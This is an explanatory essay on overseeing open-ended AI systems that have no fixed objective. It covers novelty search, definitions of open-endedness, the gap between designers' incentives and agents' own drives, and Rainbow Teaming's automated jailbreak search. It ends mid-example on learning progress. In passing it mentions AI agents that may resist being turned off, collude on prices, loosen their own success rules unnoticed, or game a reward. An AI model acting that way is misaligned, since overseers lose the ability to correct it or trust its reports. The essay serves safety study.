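# Overseeing open-ended AI systems that have no fixed objective

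## What is an open-ended AI system, and what is missing when it has no fixed objective?

An open-ended AI system keeps producing things that the people watching it find new and can still learn from. These things, which the field calls artifacts, can be tasks, skills, programs, other AI agents or ideas. The usual model is biological evolution, which has produced new forms of life for billions of years without aiming at a final form. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes in software, have tried since the early 1990s to write programs with the same property. Machine-learning researchers took up the idea later, and some of them hope that an open-ended system could one day do its own research into better AI.

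Engineers build most AI systems differently, using what *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) calls directed search. The designer writes down a formal objective, and an algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well on that objective. For a simple image classifier, the objective is the share of pictures it labels correctly, so every version gets a score, and a higher score is better.

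Their example of open-ended search is Tierra, a simulation from 1991. Its creator, Thomas Ray, put one hand-written, self-copying program into a shared computer memory and let its copies, some with errors, compete for space. The only test for a program was whether it survived and made more copies. Parasites appeared, which copied themselves using a neighbor's code, followed by hyperparasites that exploited the parasites. Ray had not specified either kind, and Tierra had no score for whether a world with parasites was better or worse than the one before.

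Directed and open-ended search differ in what Ecoffet and colleagues call the explicit incentive, the selection pressure that a designer programs into the search. In directed search, this is nearly always a direct translation of what the designer wants, while in open-ended search it is a guess about which pressures will lead, by some unknown route, to something the designer wants. Evolution, for example, produced intelligence and much else, although its explicit incentive is only to survive and reproduce. So an overseer can know exactly what pressure a system is under and still have little idea what it will produce.

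### Why anyone would drop the objective

Objectives can mislead a search. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap, and the way out is to push them together, which looks like failure. A search that keeps only the candidates closest to the goal will discard the pushing move. This problem is called deception, and a candidate like the pushing move, valuable for what it makes possible later, is called a stepping stone. The more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to know the stepping stones in advance.

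Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and selects whatever behaves differently from what came before. To measure the difference, the program keeps an archive, a stored collection of earlier artifacts that were highly novel when they first appeared. (In many later systems the archive is also the stock from which new artifacts are made.) Each new candidate $x$ gets a score equal to its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviors in the archive and the current population:

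$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbor. High scorers become the parents of the next generation, and any candidate that scores above a threshold enters the archive. Suppose the candidates are controllers for a two-legged robot. At first the robot always falls over, and controllers that make it fall in a new way score high. Once the archive holds enough ways of falling, a controller can only be different by keeping the robot upright for a bit.

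Lehman and Stanley tried this on a simulated robot in two mazes with dead ends that lead close to the goal. Directed search scored each controller by how close the robot ended up to the goal, while novelty search scored it by how far the robot ended up from other controllers' end points. On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for directed search and 4 for picking parents at random.

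People can also do the selecting, by taste. On the website Picbreeder, users with no common goal bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a screen of variants, and arrived at a recognizable skull in 74 generations. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2012) recounts that when researchers gave the same algorithm the finished skull as its target, 20 automated attempts of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce it.

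All this is a weaker case against objectives than it looks. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space, novelty search solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and directed search in 2. Robots could always end up somewhere new in the empty space, which required no skill with mazes. Woolley and Stanley likewise report that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. The walls had provided much of the guidance that an objective would otherwise provide, and a system exploring the internet or all of mathematics has very few such constraints.

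### A definition with an observer in it

Difference alone, then, is cheap. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add a second requirement. Imagine an observer, human or machine, who watches artifacts arrive one at a time and tries to predict later ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting the artifact at time $T$ after seeing only the artifacts up to time $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over chance. The system is novel if

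$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words: freeze the observer at time $t$, pick any later artifact, and there is one further on that is harder still to predict. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall T>t'>t:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An observer who has seen more of the history predicts any given future artifact better. An open-ended system meets both conditions.

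Two imaginary televisions illustrate the conditions of novelty and learnability by each failing one. A screen of random static fails on novelty because it stops surprising an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary, unrelated channels fails on learnability because every jump is a surprise, and the channels already seen do not help the observer predict the next one. A good research lab meets both conditions, since its later papers are increasingly surprising to a student who knows only today's literature, and reading the earlier papers helps the student predict the later ones.

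The formulas don't mention interestingness. Hughes and colleagues account for it through the observer's choice of error measure, which covers only what the observer cares to predict (a paper's method, say, and not its font). The observer has to fix that measure without knowledge of the system, since otherwise almost any system could count as open-ended. They concede that the learnability condition is strict, because the error must fall with every extra piece of history, and they suggest a looser version in which the error only has to be unlikely to rise. Once the observer is fixed, one can test whether a system meets the definition, for instance by measuring how well people predict the next artifact.

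Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A machine that designs aircraft is open-ended to a student of aerospace engineering, who is surprised by its designs and learns from them. It is not open-ended to a mouse, which finds every design new but learns nothing. Nor is it open-ended to a superintelligent alien who knows all about aircraft and can follow every design but finds none of them new. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, and at some point in its training, an average player can no longer work out how to improve by studying it. A system can become too advanced for its human overseers to learn from while remaining open-ended to a more capable observer, which is why Hughes and colleagues hold that for safety the human observer has to come first.

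A system can also meet the definition without exploring thoroughly. Researchers have found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn, a weakness that remained after years of surprising, instructive play.

Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long it is observed. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world by training on tasks at the edge of its ability. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), puts the number of possible tasks above $10^{40}$, so a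 large number of tasks is evidently not enough to keep a system surprising. Human memory also sets a horizon. A reader working through ever harder Wikipedia articles will at some point forget what a derivative is, and will then find the article on the chain rule harder to understand.

This definition doesn't mention objectives. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, had the clear objective of winning, but Hughes and colleagues still count it as open-ended because its successive strategies kept surprising and teaching expert players. Other researchers include the absence of a goal in the definition, as *Hyperagents* (2026) does. Artifacts that keep surprising people and the lack of a score to judge them by are separate difficulties for an overseer, and the hard cases have both.

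### What goes when the objective goes

A fixed objective helps an overseer measure progress, notice regression, decide when to stop and predict the system's behavior. Without one, the overseer can still do each of these to some extent, but never as well.

A system with no fixed objective has no built-in measure of progress. A novelty score is a poor substitute because it depends on what is already in the archive, so a behavior that scored high in the first week would score close to zero in the tenth. A steady run of high scores shows only that the system has not been repeating itself. An overseer can instead choose an outside measure afterwards, as Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) had to do in *Is this machine playing?*. They left 13 copies of a coding agent, named Eko, on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with a prompt to be curious and no task, reward or test of success. The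 agents stacked towers, drew pictures with cubes and set up bowling. To find out whether any of this amounted to learning, the researchers then wrote four measurable goals and compared the agents with fresh copies that had never seen the island. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers in an hour, compared with two of the 13 fresh ones. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the fresh ones. The two groups differed little on building the single tallest tower.

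That is solid evidence of progress on what the researchers thought to test, but it doesn't cover anything else the agents did. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, describe a deeper form of this problem, which they call the verifier gap. Some ideas, such as a drug candidate, may take years to test, but everyone knows what success would look like. A new concept can be harder to check because the problems that would show its value cannot yet be stated, so no external measure can identify that value when the concept first appears. Entropy, for example, proved its value through the theories and technologies it made possible, rather than by improving an existing metric.

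Regression is even harder to see. A falling score would reveal it, but the agents on the island had no score. One agent wrote in its memory file that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing worked better. This was false, and the note was still there at the end of the thirty hours. It was discovered because the agent did badly on the tower tests. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of the false belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. An overseer without a score can still read the memory files and compare a system with its earlier self, but has to know roughly what to look for. A decline may also be a step toward later progress, just as pushing the fingers together is a step toward escaping the finger trap.

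Even novelty search needs a goal to determine when a run should stop. Lehman and Stanley checked whether each robot had reached the maze's exit, because otherwise the program would have kept looking for new places for robots to stand. Without a goal, a run usually ends when the budget runs out. The island runs lasted thirty hours because the researchers had chosen that limit. Another possible signal is novelty levelling off, as AdA's did, but this only shows that the system has stopped producing new things, not whether the results were any good. Waiting for a useful result can also take a lot of computation. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that FunSearch, a DeepMind system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, needed about a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing bins, even though it could score every program it wrote.

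Without a fixed objective, a system's behavior is also harder to predict. When a system learns from a fixed reward, Sheth and colleagues observe, one can at least expect high-reward behavior to be more likely than low-reward behavior. That expectation doesn't rule out surprises. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robotic vacuum cleaner, rewarded for the dirt it collects, that might puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever. Still, a person could have guessed at that failure by asking what would raise the score, a question that has no answer when there is no objective. By the novelty condition, an overseer who stops learning will keep meeting artifacts that are harder to predict, though by the learnability condition, one who keeps learning will predict them better. A restricted setting also helps, because an agent with six commands on one island has a limited range of behavior. Even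 there, 13 agents with identical starting points shared many activities but developed differently. One spent most of its time laying out figures on the ground and never set foot on a raised platform.

Along with these measurements, the overseer loses a way to correct the system. Engineers who dislike what a directed system does can rewrite its objective and retrain it, but Hughes and colleagues note that open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective to rewrite.

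### Where real systems stand

Sheth and colleagues describe a continuum from static models to fully open-ended ones, with chatbots that have lasting memory and agents that modify themselves somewhere along it. For oversight, it is useful to ask which parts of each system are still evaluated by a score.

| System | What it keeps producing | Where a score survives |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on a fixed benchmark | Answers to set tasks | The benchmark |
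| AlphaGo | Strategies for Go | Winning or losing |
| AdA | Skills on a changing pool of tasks | A goal and a reward in every task |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | New versions of its own code | Coding benchmarks |
| Novelty search | New behaviors | Distance from the archive |
| Eko | Its own activities and rules | Nowhere during the run |

AdA shows how much of an "open-ended" system can be ordinary directed search. Each task has a goal, defined as a true-or-false condition in the simulated world, and the agent gets a reward only when that condition holds. The open-ended part is the choice of tasks. One of the team's methods for choosing them keeps a fixed-size archive of the tasks on which the agent seems to have the most left to gain, and replaces the least promising one when it finds a better one. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), which introduced the first version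 of this world, also sets out a goal, a metric and an evaluation space for measuring progress.

Self-modifying agents go further. The system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) rewrites its own code, keeps earlier versions in an archive and is tested on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. Versions that perform well are more likely to become parents, but weaker ones stay available, and according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), some of the key innovations came through lower-scoring ancestors. The search can therefore take indirect routes, but its results are still scored on fixed benchmarks.

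The most open-ended systems invent their own tasks and also decide what counts as success. Some of these still contain a filter that people designed. OMNI-EPIC, for example, writes new tasks as code and has a language model judge which are interesting. Eko had no such filter. One of the island agents claimed a record of fifty juggling cycles, then found from its log that the supposed catches had come too quickly for the cube to have been in the air at all. It withdrew the record and tried again under stricter rules. A supervisor would welcome that correction, but the agent was also free to loosen its rules, and nothing would have flagged the change.

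Even Eko has some direction. Its instructions describe it as curious and easily bored, and its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.7, went through directed training. Earlier systems have much more direction. Cloos and colleagues, reviewing them, find that an engineered signal or generator still defines what counts as development: prediction error, novelty, fitness, reward, or learning progress, which is the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task. Cao and Yang point out that AI-driven discovery has moved fastest where checking is easy and automatic, as in code and mathematics, so people build systems in those areas. Most systems called "open-ended" today therefore still have a score somewhere, and most of what researchers know about overseeing them comes from cases where the overseer could use that score.

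## Does open-endedness create dangers of its own?

A system without a score is harder to oversee, but it may be no more dangerous than a directed system, since directed systems go wrong too. Two papers argue that open-endedness adds dangers of its own. Ecoffet and colleagues examine the gap between what a designer wants and what the designer programs. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, start from the definition of open-endedness and argue that novelty itself makes a system hard to predict and control.

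### From the designer's hopes to the agents' own incentives

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels of objectives. The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes to get from the search, such as a solution to a practical problem or a general artificial intelligence, along with the usually unspoken wish that nobody is harmed. The explicit incentive is what the experimenter programs. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents also acquire incentives of their own, which nobody specified.

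The explicit incentive can differ from the ideal objective. Directed search has this problem too, as the example of the vacuum cleaner with the punctured bag shows. In open-ended search, the two differ from the start because the explicit incentive is only a guess. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't design the products.

Agents can also end up pursuing something other than the explicit incentive. Hunger helped our ancestors survive and reproduce when food was scarce, but in rich countries today, more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Our appetite stayed the same while our surroundings changed, and an agent bred in a simulation could similarly bring a drive into the real world that no longer suits its surroundings. An overseer can't infer such drives from the search rule. Nor can they infer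 whether the agent will let people turn it off, which would matter most in an emergency.

A recent experiment shows how quickly selection can change a trait that the designer neither rewarded nor penalized. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up markets of 20 AI agents. All ran the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In every round the agents got the same arithmetic problem (one product of five-digit numbers minus another) and earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free, but each token of output, roughly a word or part of a word, cost one unit. Bankrupt agents were removed and replaced by agents with reworded copies of the most profitable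 agents' prompts. The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory.

After 25 rounds, accuracy in the first market had risen from 37% to 94%. In the second it had fallen from 37% to 10%, and the average answer had shrunk from 309 tokens to 160. Agents were under pressure to write less, because one that started with 1,000 units and wrote 309 tokens per answer would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. But long workings also made answers more accurate. Across all agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. In control runs, where agents were replaced at random, accuracy rose to 67%, though the rise wasn't statistically significant, so the rewording alone doesn't explain the collapse.

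The experiment was easier to monitor than an open-ended system might be, though. Pilgrim and colleagues picked arithmetic because they already knew that shorter workings come with worse answers, and they could measure the fall in accuracy because every problem has a right answer. The overseer of an open-ended system may not know which traits change together, and may have no measure comparable to accuracy.

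### When escaping the incentive is the good part

In Ecoffet and colleagues' main example, the gap between incentives and behavior seems beneficial. They treat biological evolution as if somebody had set it up to produce beneficial general intelligence. Evolution did produce humans, but humans then escaped the incentive to survive and reproduce. Sexual desire had encouraged reproduction, but people invented birth control. Reason had helped people survive, and they used it to ask where their desires came from and whether to follow them.

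Ecoffet and colleagues call this transcending the incentive, and they argue that nearly everything of moral worth came from it. Anyone who organized society purely to maximize offspring would cut out love, justice, creativity and deep thought as inefficient.

This conflicts with the usual approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Alignment researchers typically try to specify human preferences, make them the AI's objective, and keep the AI's own incentives from diverging from that objective. Their standard example of the danger is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary superintelligence that turns everything it can into paperclips, even though it could understand how trivial that goal is. The example relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of ability can go with any goal. If so, a highly capable system may not abandon a bad objective,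 so its designers need to give it the right one.

In open-ended search, however, the designer wants something other than what the explicit incentive rewards. Someone who breeds agents for survival, hoping to get wisdom, needs those agents to eventually care about something besides survival, so an agent that stayed perfectly faithful to its incentive would be a failure.

Both camps want the agents' incentives to end up close to the ideal objective. The top-down approach holds the agent to a carefully written goal, while the open-ended approach gives the agent a crude goal and relies on it to move from there toward the ideal. The main question is whether there is any reason to expect the agent to move in that direction.

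Evolution is weak evidence for that because it is a single case judged by its own products. Humans approve of where humans ended up, but another reflective species might equally approve of an outcome humans would find appalling. Evolution also has no ideal objective of its own, and Ecoffet and colleagues supplied one only for the sake of the exercise. If a breeder really had wanted as many offspring as possible, birth control would be a clear alignment failure. Some escapes from evolution's incentive, such as drug addiction, are also harmful to humans.

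Ecoffet and colleagues see part of this difficulty when they ask how inevitable human-like morality was. They describe the evidence on whether evolution would repeat itself as nuanced. They also point out that if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are objective facts, capable agents may be more likely to reason their way to the same morals as ours. That would supply a direction, but philosophers still dispute moral realism, and it would be a strange basis for a safety case.

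### Unpredictability and the rest of the list

Sheth and colleagues borrow from risk management and define safety as the ability to identify, assess and mitigate risks. They reject a common engineering definition, the absence of errors, because nobody can list in advance the errors of a system that keeps going beyond its design. By their definition, anything that stops people from assessing a system is a safety problem, even if no harm has occurred.

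The first danger is unpredictability. An open-ended system might produce scientific discoveries, a few of them dangerous, such as the recipe for a new virus. Its operators can't tell at the start which discoveries it will reach, and the novelty condition implies that their initial forecasts will become less accurate as it runs.

An open-ended system is harder to control because its designer has no objective to adjust, and because guidance that suited it early on may no longer fit once it has new abilities. Its goals can also change over its lifetime, so a test of its values can go out of date. Components that are harmless on their own can combine into a harmful whole. Sheth and colleagues describe agents that don't want to hurt anyone but whose incentives push them into a situation where hurting others is necessary.

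The other technical worry is that an open-ended system's behavior is hard to trace. Operators can't easily reproduce a run, because they can't recreate all the feedback and intermediate states. They also can't change one starting condition to see what it does, because that change sets off a cascade of others. In a small example of this, the 13 agents on the simulated island had identical starting points but developed differently.

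The rest of the list covers wasted resources, a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, and effects on society. Machines might invent things faster than institutions can adapt, people's preferences might shift to suit what the machines produce, and it may be unclear who is responsible for an outcome that nobody designed.

Much of this isn't specific to open-ended systems. Any agent with lasting memory can change until its safety test no longer applies, and ordinary automated traders can interact badly. Traceability also seems less hopeless given that a run can be recorded even if it can't be repeated. Pilgrim and colleagues traced every line of prompts back to its founder and found that in 8 of the 10 runs of the token market, the whole final population descended from a single founder. Such records let an overseer work out where an artifact came from, though perhaps not why it won. The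 missing objective and the unpredictability do seem specific to open-ended systems, which have both by design.

### Does unpredictable mean unmanageable?

Sheth and colleagues have since revised the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, under the title *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. In this version they extend the argument from predicting artifacts to approving them. In simplified notation, let $C_t(A)$ mean that an observer whose knowledge stops at time $t$ can correctly vouch for artifact $A$. The claim then has this form:

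$$C_t(A_t)\quad\text{and}\quad\exists t^*>t:\ \neg C_t(A_{t^*})$$

An approval that is sound today will fail for some later artifact. This doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, as Sheth and colleagues acknowledge, because both conditions concern prediction, not harm.

The subscript $t$ also matters because it is the same in both halves, so the observer who fails at time $t^*$ is one who stopped learning at time $t$. The natural remedy is to keep observing, since under the learnability condition an observer who does so gets better at predicting any given future artifact.

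That isn't fully reassuring either. An overseer who is completely up to date cares about the error in predicting the very next artifact, $\ell(T-1,T)$, and the definition leaves open whether that error grows or shrinks. Here are three simple error functions, all of which satisfy both novelty and learnability:

| Error $\ell(t,T)$ | Next-artifact error at $T=10$ | At $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{T}-\sqrt{t}$ | 0.16 | 0.05 |
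| $T-t$ | 1 | 1 |
| $T^2-t^2$ | 19 | 199 |

In all three cases, an observer who stops learning falls further behind. An observer who keeps learning finds the first system increasingly easy to follow, the second equally hard throughout, and the third increasingly hard. All three count as open-ended, so an overseer can't tell from the label alone which kind of system this is.

A large prediction error does not necessarily mean danger. A spectator may have no idea where AlphaGo will play next and still be certain that the move will only put a stone on a board. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for self-improving systems in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*. They say that lasting change is not necessarily unsafe, but becomes a safety matter when it affects later safety properties or alters how the system chooses future changes.

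The argument from novelty to unmanageable risk therefore needs another premise, such as that harm occurs before the observer has learned enough. Learnability describes averages over a long history, but a single virus recipe is enough for a disaster. This premise is most plausible when a system acts directly on the world, or when people can't take back what it has published.

The harm may also lie outside what the observer is learning. The observer's error measure covers only the features the observer wants to predict. A chemist who follows a system's new molecules to predict their strength as painkillers could get very good at this without learning anything about their toxicity.

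Human observers might also become unable to understand the artifacts a system produces. The system would then no longer be open-ended for them, as Hughes and colleagues point out, but it could keep running.

Each premise holds only for some systems. A program that breeds pictures on an isolated computer satisfies none of them in any worrying way, but an autonomous biology laboratory could satisfy all three. The frozen-observer argument shows that a single approval at launch isn't enough, which is why Sheth and colleagues call for continuous evaluation. Their stronger 2025 claim about "inherent unpredictability and uncontrollability" depends on the extra premises, which must be argued for case by case.

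### Open-ended search as a safety tool

Some researchers see open-endedness as useful for safety, because a search for novelty can find weaknesses that people would miss. In the best-known example, *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) automated red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points. They attacked chatbots with prompts meant to draw out unsafe replies.

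The archive is a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, and each cell holds the best prompt found so far. In each round, the program takes a stored prompt, picks a different cell and has a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell. The target chatbot answers the new prompt, and another language model judges whether the answer is more unsafe than the answer to the cell's current prompt. If it is, the new prompt replaces the current one. A prompt about planning a crime can thus turn into one about fraud. A version of the program that ignored the stored prompts did worse.

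After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the attack prompts in the archive worked against Llama 2-chat 7B, a small chatbot from Meta. Samvelyan and colleagues then trained the chatbot to refuse prompts from 12 such archives and tested it on 300 prompts from three others. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the retrained chatbot, the success rate reached 39%.

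The two figures illustrate the problem of the frozen observer. Anyone who tested the chatbot only on the 300 held-out prompts would have passed it, but a fresh search still broke it. Updating also helped, since 39% is much lower than 92%. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of attack and training to help more.

Later work alternates attack and defence continuously. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a defender trained together with an attacker became more robust than one trained against a fixed attacker. OpenAI now uses the same idea on its commercial models, but Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved" in *GPT-Red* (2026).

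Sheth and colleagues accept all this as a real benefit but argue that the risks still need analysis, since the same mechanisms can produce failures that are harder to predict. The evidence supports them, mostly because Rainbow Teaming isn't very open-ended. People chose the risk categories and attack styles in advance, and a judge scores every prompt against a clear standard. It shows that searching for variety is useful when somebody has already decided what counts as success, which nobody has done in the hard cases.

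### Cooperation without a designer

A second group of optimists expects cooperation to emerge on its own when many agents interact, so that the system would partly regulate itself. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026) provides some small-scale evidence for this. Its groups of three language-model agents had no memory between turns, only messages and a shared text store that steadily decayed. Without being told to, the agents cooperated and worked out ways to manage the store.

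Whether cooperation lasts seems to depend on details that few people would think of as safety features. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a giving game over ten generations, in which the more successful half passed advice to newcomers. Cooperation grew among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only weakly among those running Gemini 1.5 Flash, while agents running GPT-4o ended up refusing to give at all. These are old models, so how much they differed matters more than which one cooperated most.

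Larger groups do worse. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three newer models write strategies, some under selfish instructions and some under public-spirited ones, for games in which individual and common interests clash. In one game, players could pay a unit into a common pot, which was doubled and split equally. Each contribution benefits the group, but the contributor gets back only half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 units in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever setup was earning more. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up poorer.

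Their agents were anonymous and couldn't talk to each other, which rules out reputation and bargaining, and the simulated users could only copy existing setups. The result therefore shows that cooperation can't be relied on, but not that open-ended populations must turn selfish. Sheth and colleagues likewise reply that coordination in a controlled setting is no evidence of reliable self-regulation over a long run. Even dependable cooperation among agents might still not benefit people. Vallinder and Hughes worry about agents that cooperate too well, for example by colluding on prices for the firms they represent.

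### Can anyone enforce the constraints?

Skeptics say that open-ended systems are so hard to constrain that safety measures will either fail or stifle the creativity that made the systems worth building. Sheth and colleagues answer that they don't want to restrict development broadly, and that spotting risks early avoids both harmful failures and panicky regulation later. This addresses the worry about stifling creativity but not the worry that safety measures will fail, because spotting a risk is of limited use to someone who can't do anything about it. If constraints really are unenforceable, the natural conclusion is to keep such systems away from anything important, which would strengthen the case for caution.

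Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations on this question and call the evidence inconclusive. Their examples from biology include both successes and failures. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads that people released in Australia wrecked ecosystems without affecting the problem they were meant to solve.

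The fox breeders could inspect every generation, knew what tameness looked like and decided which animals had young, whereas nobody chose which toads bred once they were loose. This suggests that an overseer can steer an open-ended process while it is contained, provided the overseer can recognize the trait that matters. There is much less reason to think an overseer can steer a process that has already escaped, or control traits that aren't visible.

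### Before deployment or alongside development?

Hughes and colleagues want researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem", because the right safety measures may depend on how a particular system works. They treat safety as a minimum specification. They think a system that people can't understand or direct is useless as well as unsafe, because it may end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. They therefore argue that nobody should try to build one.

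This gives developers a selfish reason to care about some dangers, but not all of them. A clear recipe for a virus, for example, is learnable but still dangerous. Hughes and colleagues therefore list dangerous uses and hasty actions as separate problems, and a company could leave those for later while it solves the problems that make its product unusable.

Sheth and colleagues want the safety work done before large-scale deployment, and want policymakers to require audits of sufficiently capable systems. The paper is milder than its new title, which sounds like a demand to stop until safety is solved. They say that creativity doesn't have to wait until people fully understand safety, and that their main concern is unconstrained deployment where failures could be severe or irreversible. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, a summary from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, where one of the paper's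 authors works, even describes safety research advancing "alongside capabilities", which is close to what Hughes and colleagues ask for.

The two positions are mostly about different stages. A laboratory could develop safety and open-endedness together and still refuse to release the result until it met some standard. The disagreement is over how much anyone can find out before release. Hughes and colleagues expect that some problems may be impossible to foresee and solvable only as they arise, and they want systems whose safety improves with each failure. It is reasonable to hope for this where failures are small, but relying on it would be a bad plan for a failure like the virus recipe.

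By Sheth and colleagues' own argument, an approval at launch goes out of date as the system changes, so no amount of testing beforehand is enough. Their phrase "before deployment" makes most sense as a demand that there be a way to check the system repeatedly, and to stop it if it fails a check, before it starts running.

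## How can an overseer tell a productive detour from drift?

Repeated checks help only if the overseer knows what to check for. EURISKO, an early self-improving program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, rewrote and tested its own rules of thumb for solving problems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and pruned rules that had drifted in unproductive directions.

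That user had to tell drift from a productive detour. Drift is a change in what a system does, or in what it works on, that its overseers would not endorse. A productive detour also leads away from anything obviously useful, but it later leads to something valuable. Halfway through, the two can look identical, just as a person who pushes their fingers further into a finger trap to get free seems to be getting more stuck.

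A fixed objective makes this easier because the overseer can use one score to judge novelty, value and safety together. Suppose a program plans delivery routes, and its score rewards short journeys and subtracts points for speeding. A rising score suggests that the program is still finding something new, that its routes are worth having and that the vans are driving safely, though it can be wrong about all three. Without an objective, the overseer has to judge novelty, value and safety separately, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it could produce an endless supply of nonsense poems that are new and safe but that few people want, or a cheap new explosive that some buyers would value but that is unsafe.

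### What prediction errors can show

The definition of open-endedness offers a way to approach the question of novelty, through an observer's prediction errors. Suppose a system produces four artifacts. An observer who stops learning after the first has errors of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 on the other three. An observer who keeps learning tries to predict artifact 4 three times, after seeing one, two and three artifacts, and the error falls from 2.0 to 1.4 to 0.9. Here are those invented numbers beside three other cases:

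| System | Errors on artifacts 2, 3 and 4 after seeing only artifact 1 | Errors on artifact 4 after seeing 1, 2 and 3 artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended system | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 2.0, 1.4, 0.9 |
| Television static, already learned | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Television switched to unrelated channels | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 |
| Inventor of ever better poisons | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 2.0, 1.4, 0.9 |

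Neither television is open-ended under the definition by Hughes and colleagues. The error for the static never rises, and more watching doesn't reduce the error for the changing channels. An overseer who looked only at the middle column would mistake the changing channels for open-endedness.

The poison inventor has exactly the same numbers as the open-ended system because it is also open-ended. Its poisons keep surprising a chemist, who keeps learning from them. Choosing a different error measure wouldn't solve this. Tracking the chemist's toxicity predictions, for example, would show an overseer how wrong they were, but not whether the substances turned out much safer or much deadlier than expected.

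A table with four artifacts can't establish that a system is open-ended, because the novelty condition covers an endless sequence and the system might make nothing new after artifact 5. A long predictable stretch doesn't refute novelty either, since something harder to predict may still follow. The learnability condition is easier to refute because it requires the prediction error to fall with every extra piece of history. But the definition uses average errors, and Hughes and colleagues suggest estimating them by watching identical copies of the system, which multiplies the computation needed.

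Some researchers doubt that any such measurement can work. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), a study of lifelike patterns in a simulated world, repeats the objection that truly open-ended behavior will move outside any measure defined beforehand. Hughes and colleagues think an observer outside the system makes measurement possible. They are partly right, since the observer's predictions can keep up with the system, but the observer can still miss an artifact that matters for a reason the chosen error measure doesn't capture.

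### Learning progress

Many systems that invent tasks also include a test of success for each task. An overseer can then look at learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate. A common way to calculate it comes from *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), in which the agents played the video game Minecraft. The program keeps two running averages for each task. Write $s_n$ for the success rate on test $n$ and $a$ for a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the averages react:

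$$f_n=(1-a)f_{n-1}+a\,s_n \qquad g_n=(1-a)g_{n-1}+a\,f_n$$

The fast average $f$ follows the test results, and the slow average $g$ follows $f$. Learning progress is the gap $f_n-g_n$. Suppose both averages start at zero, $a$ is 0.5, and an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts on the first test and 80% on every later one:

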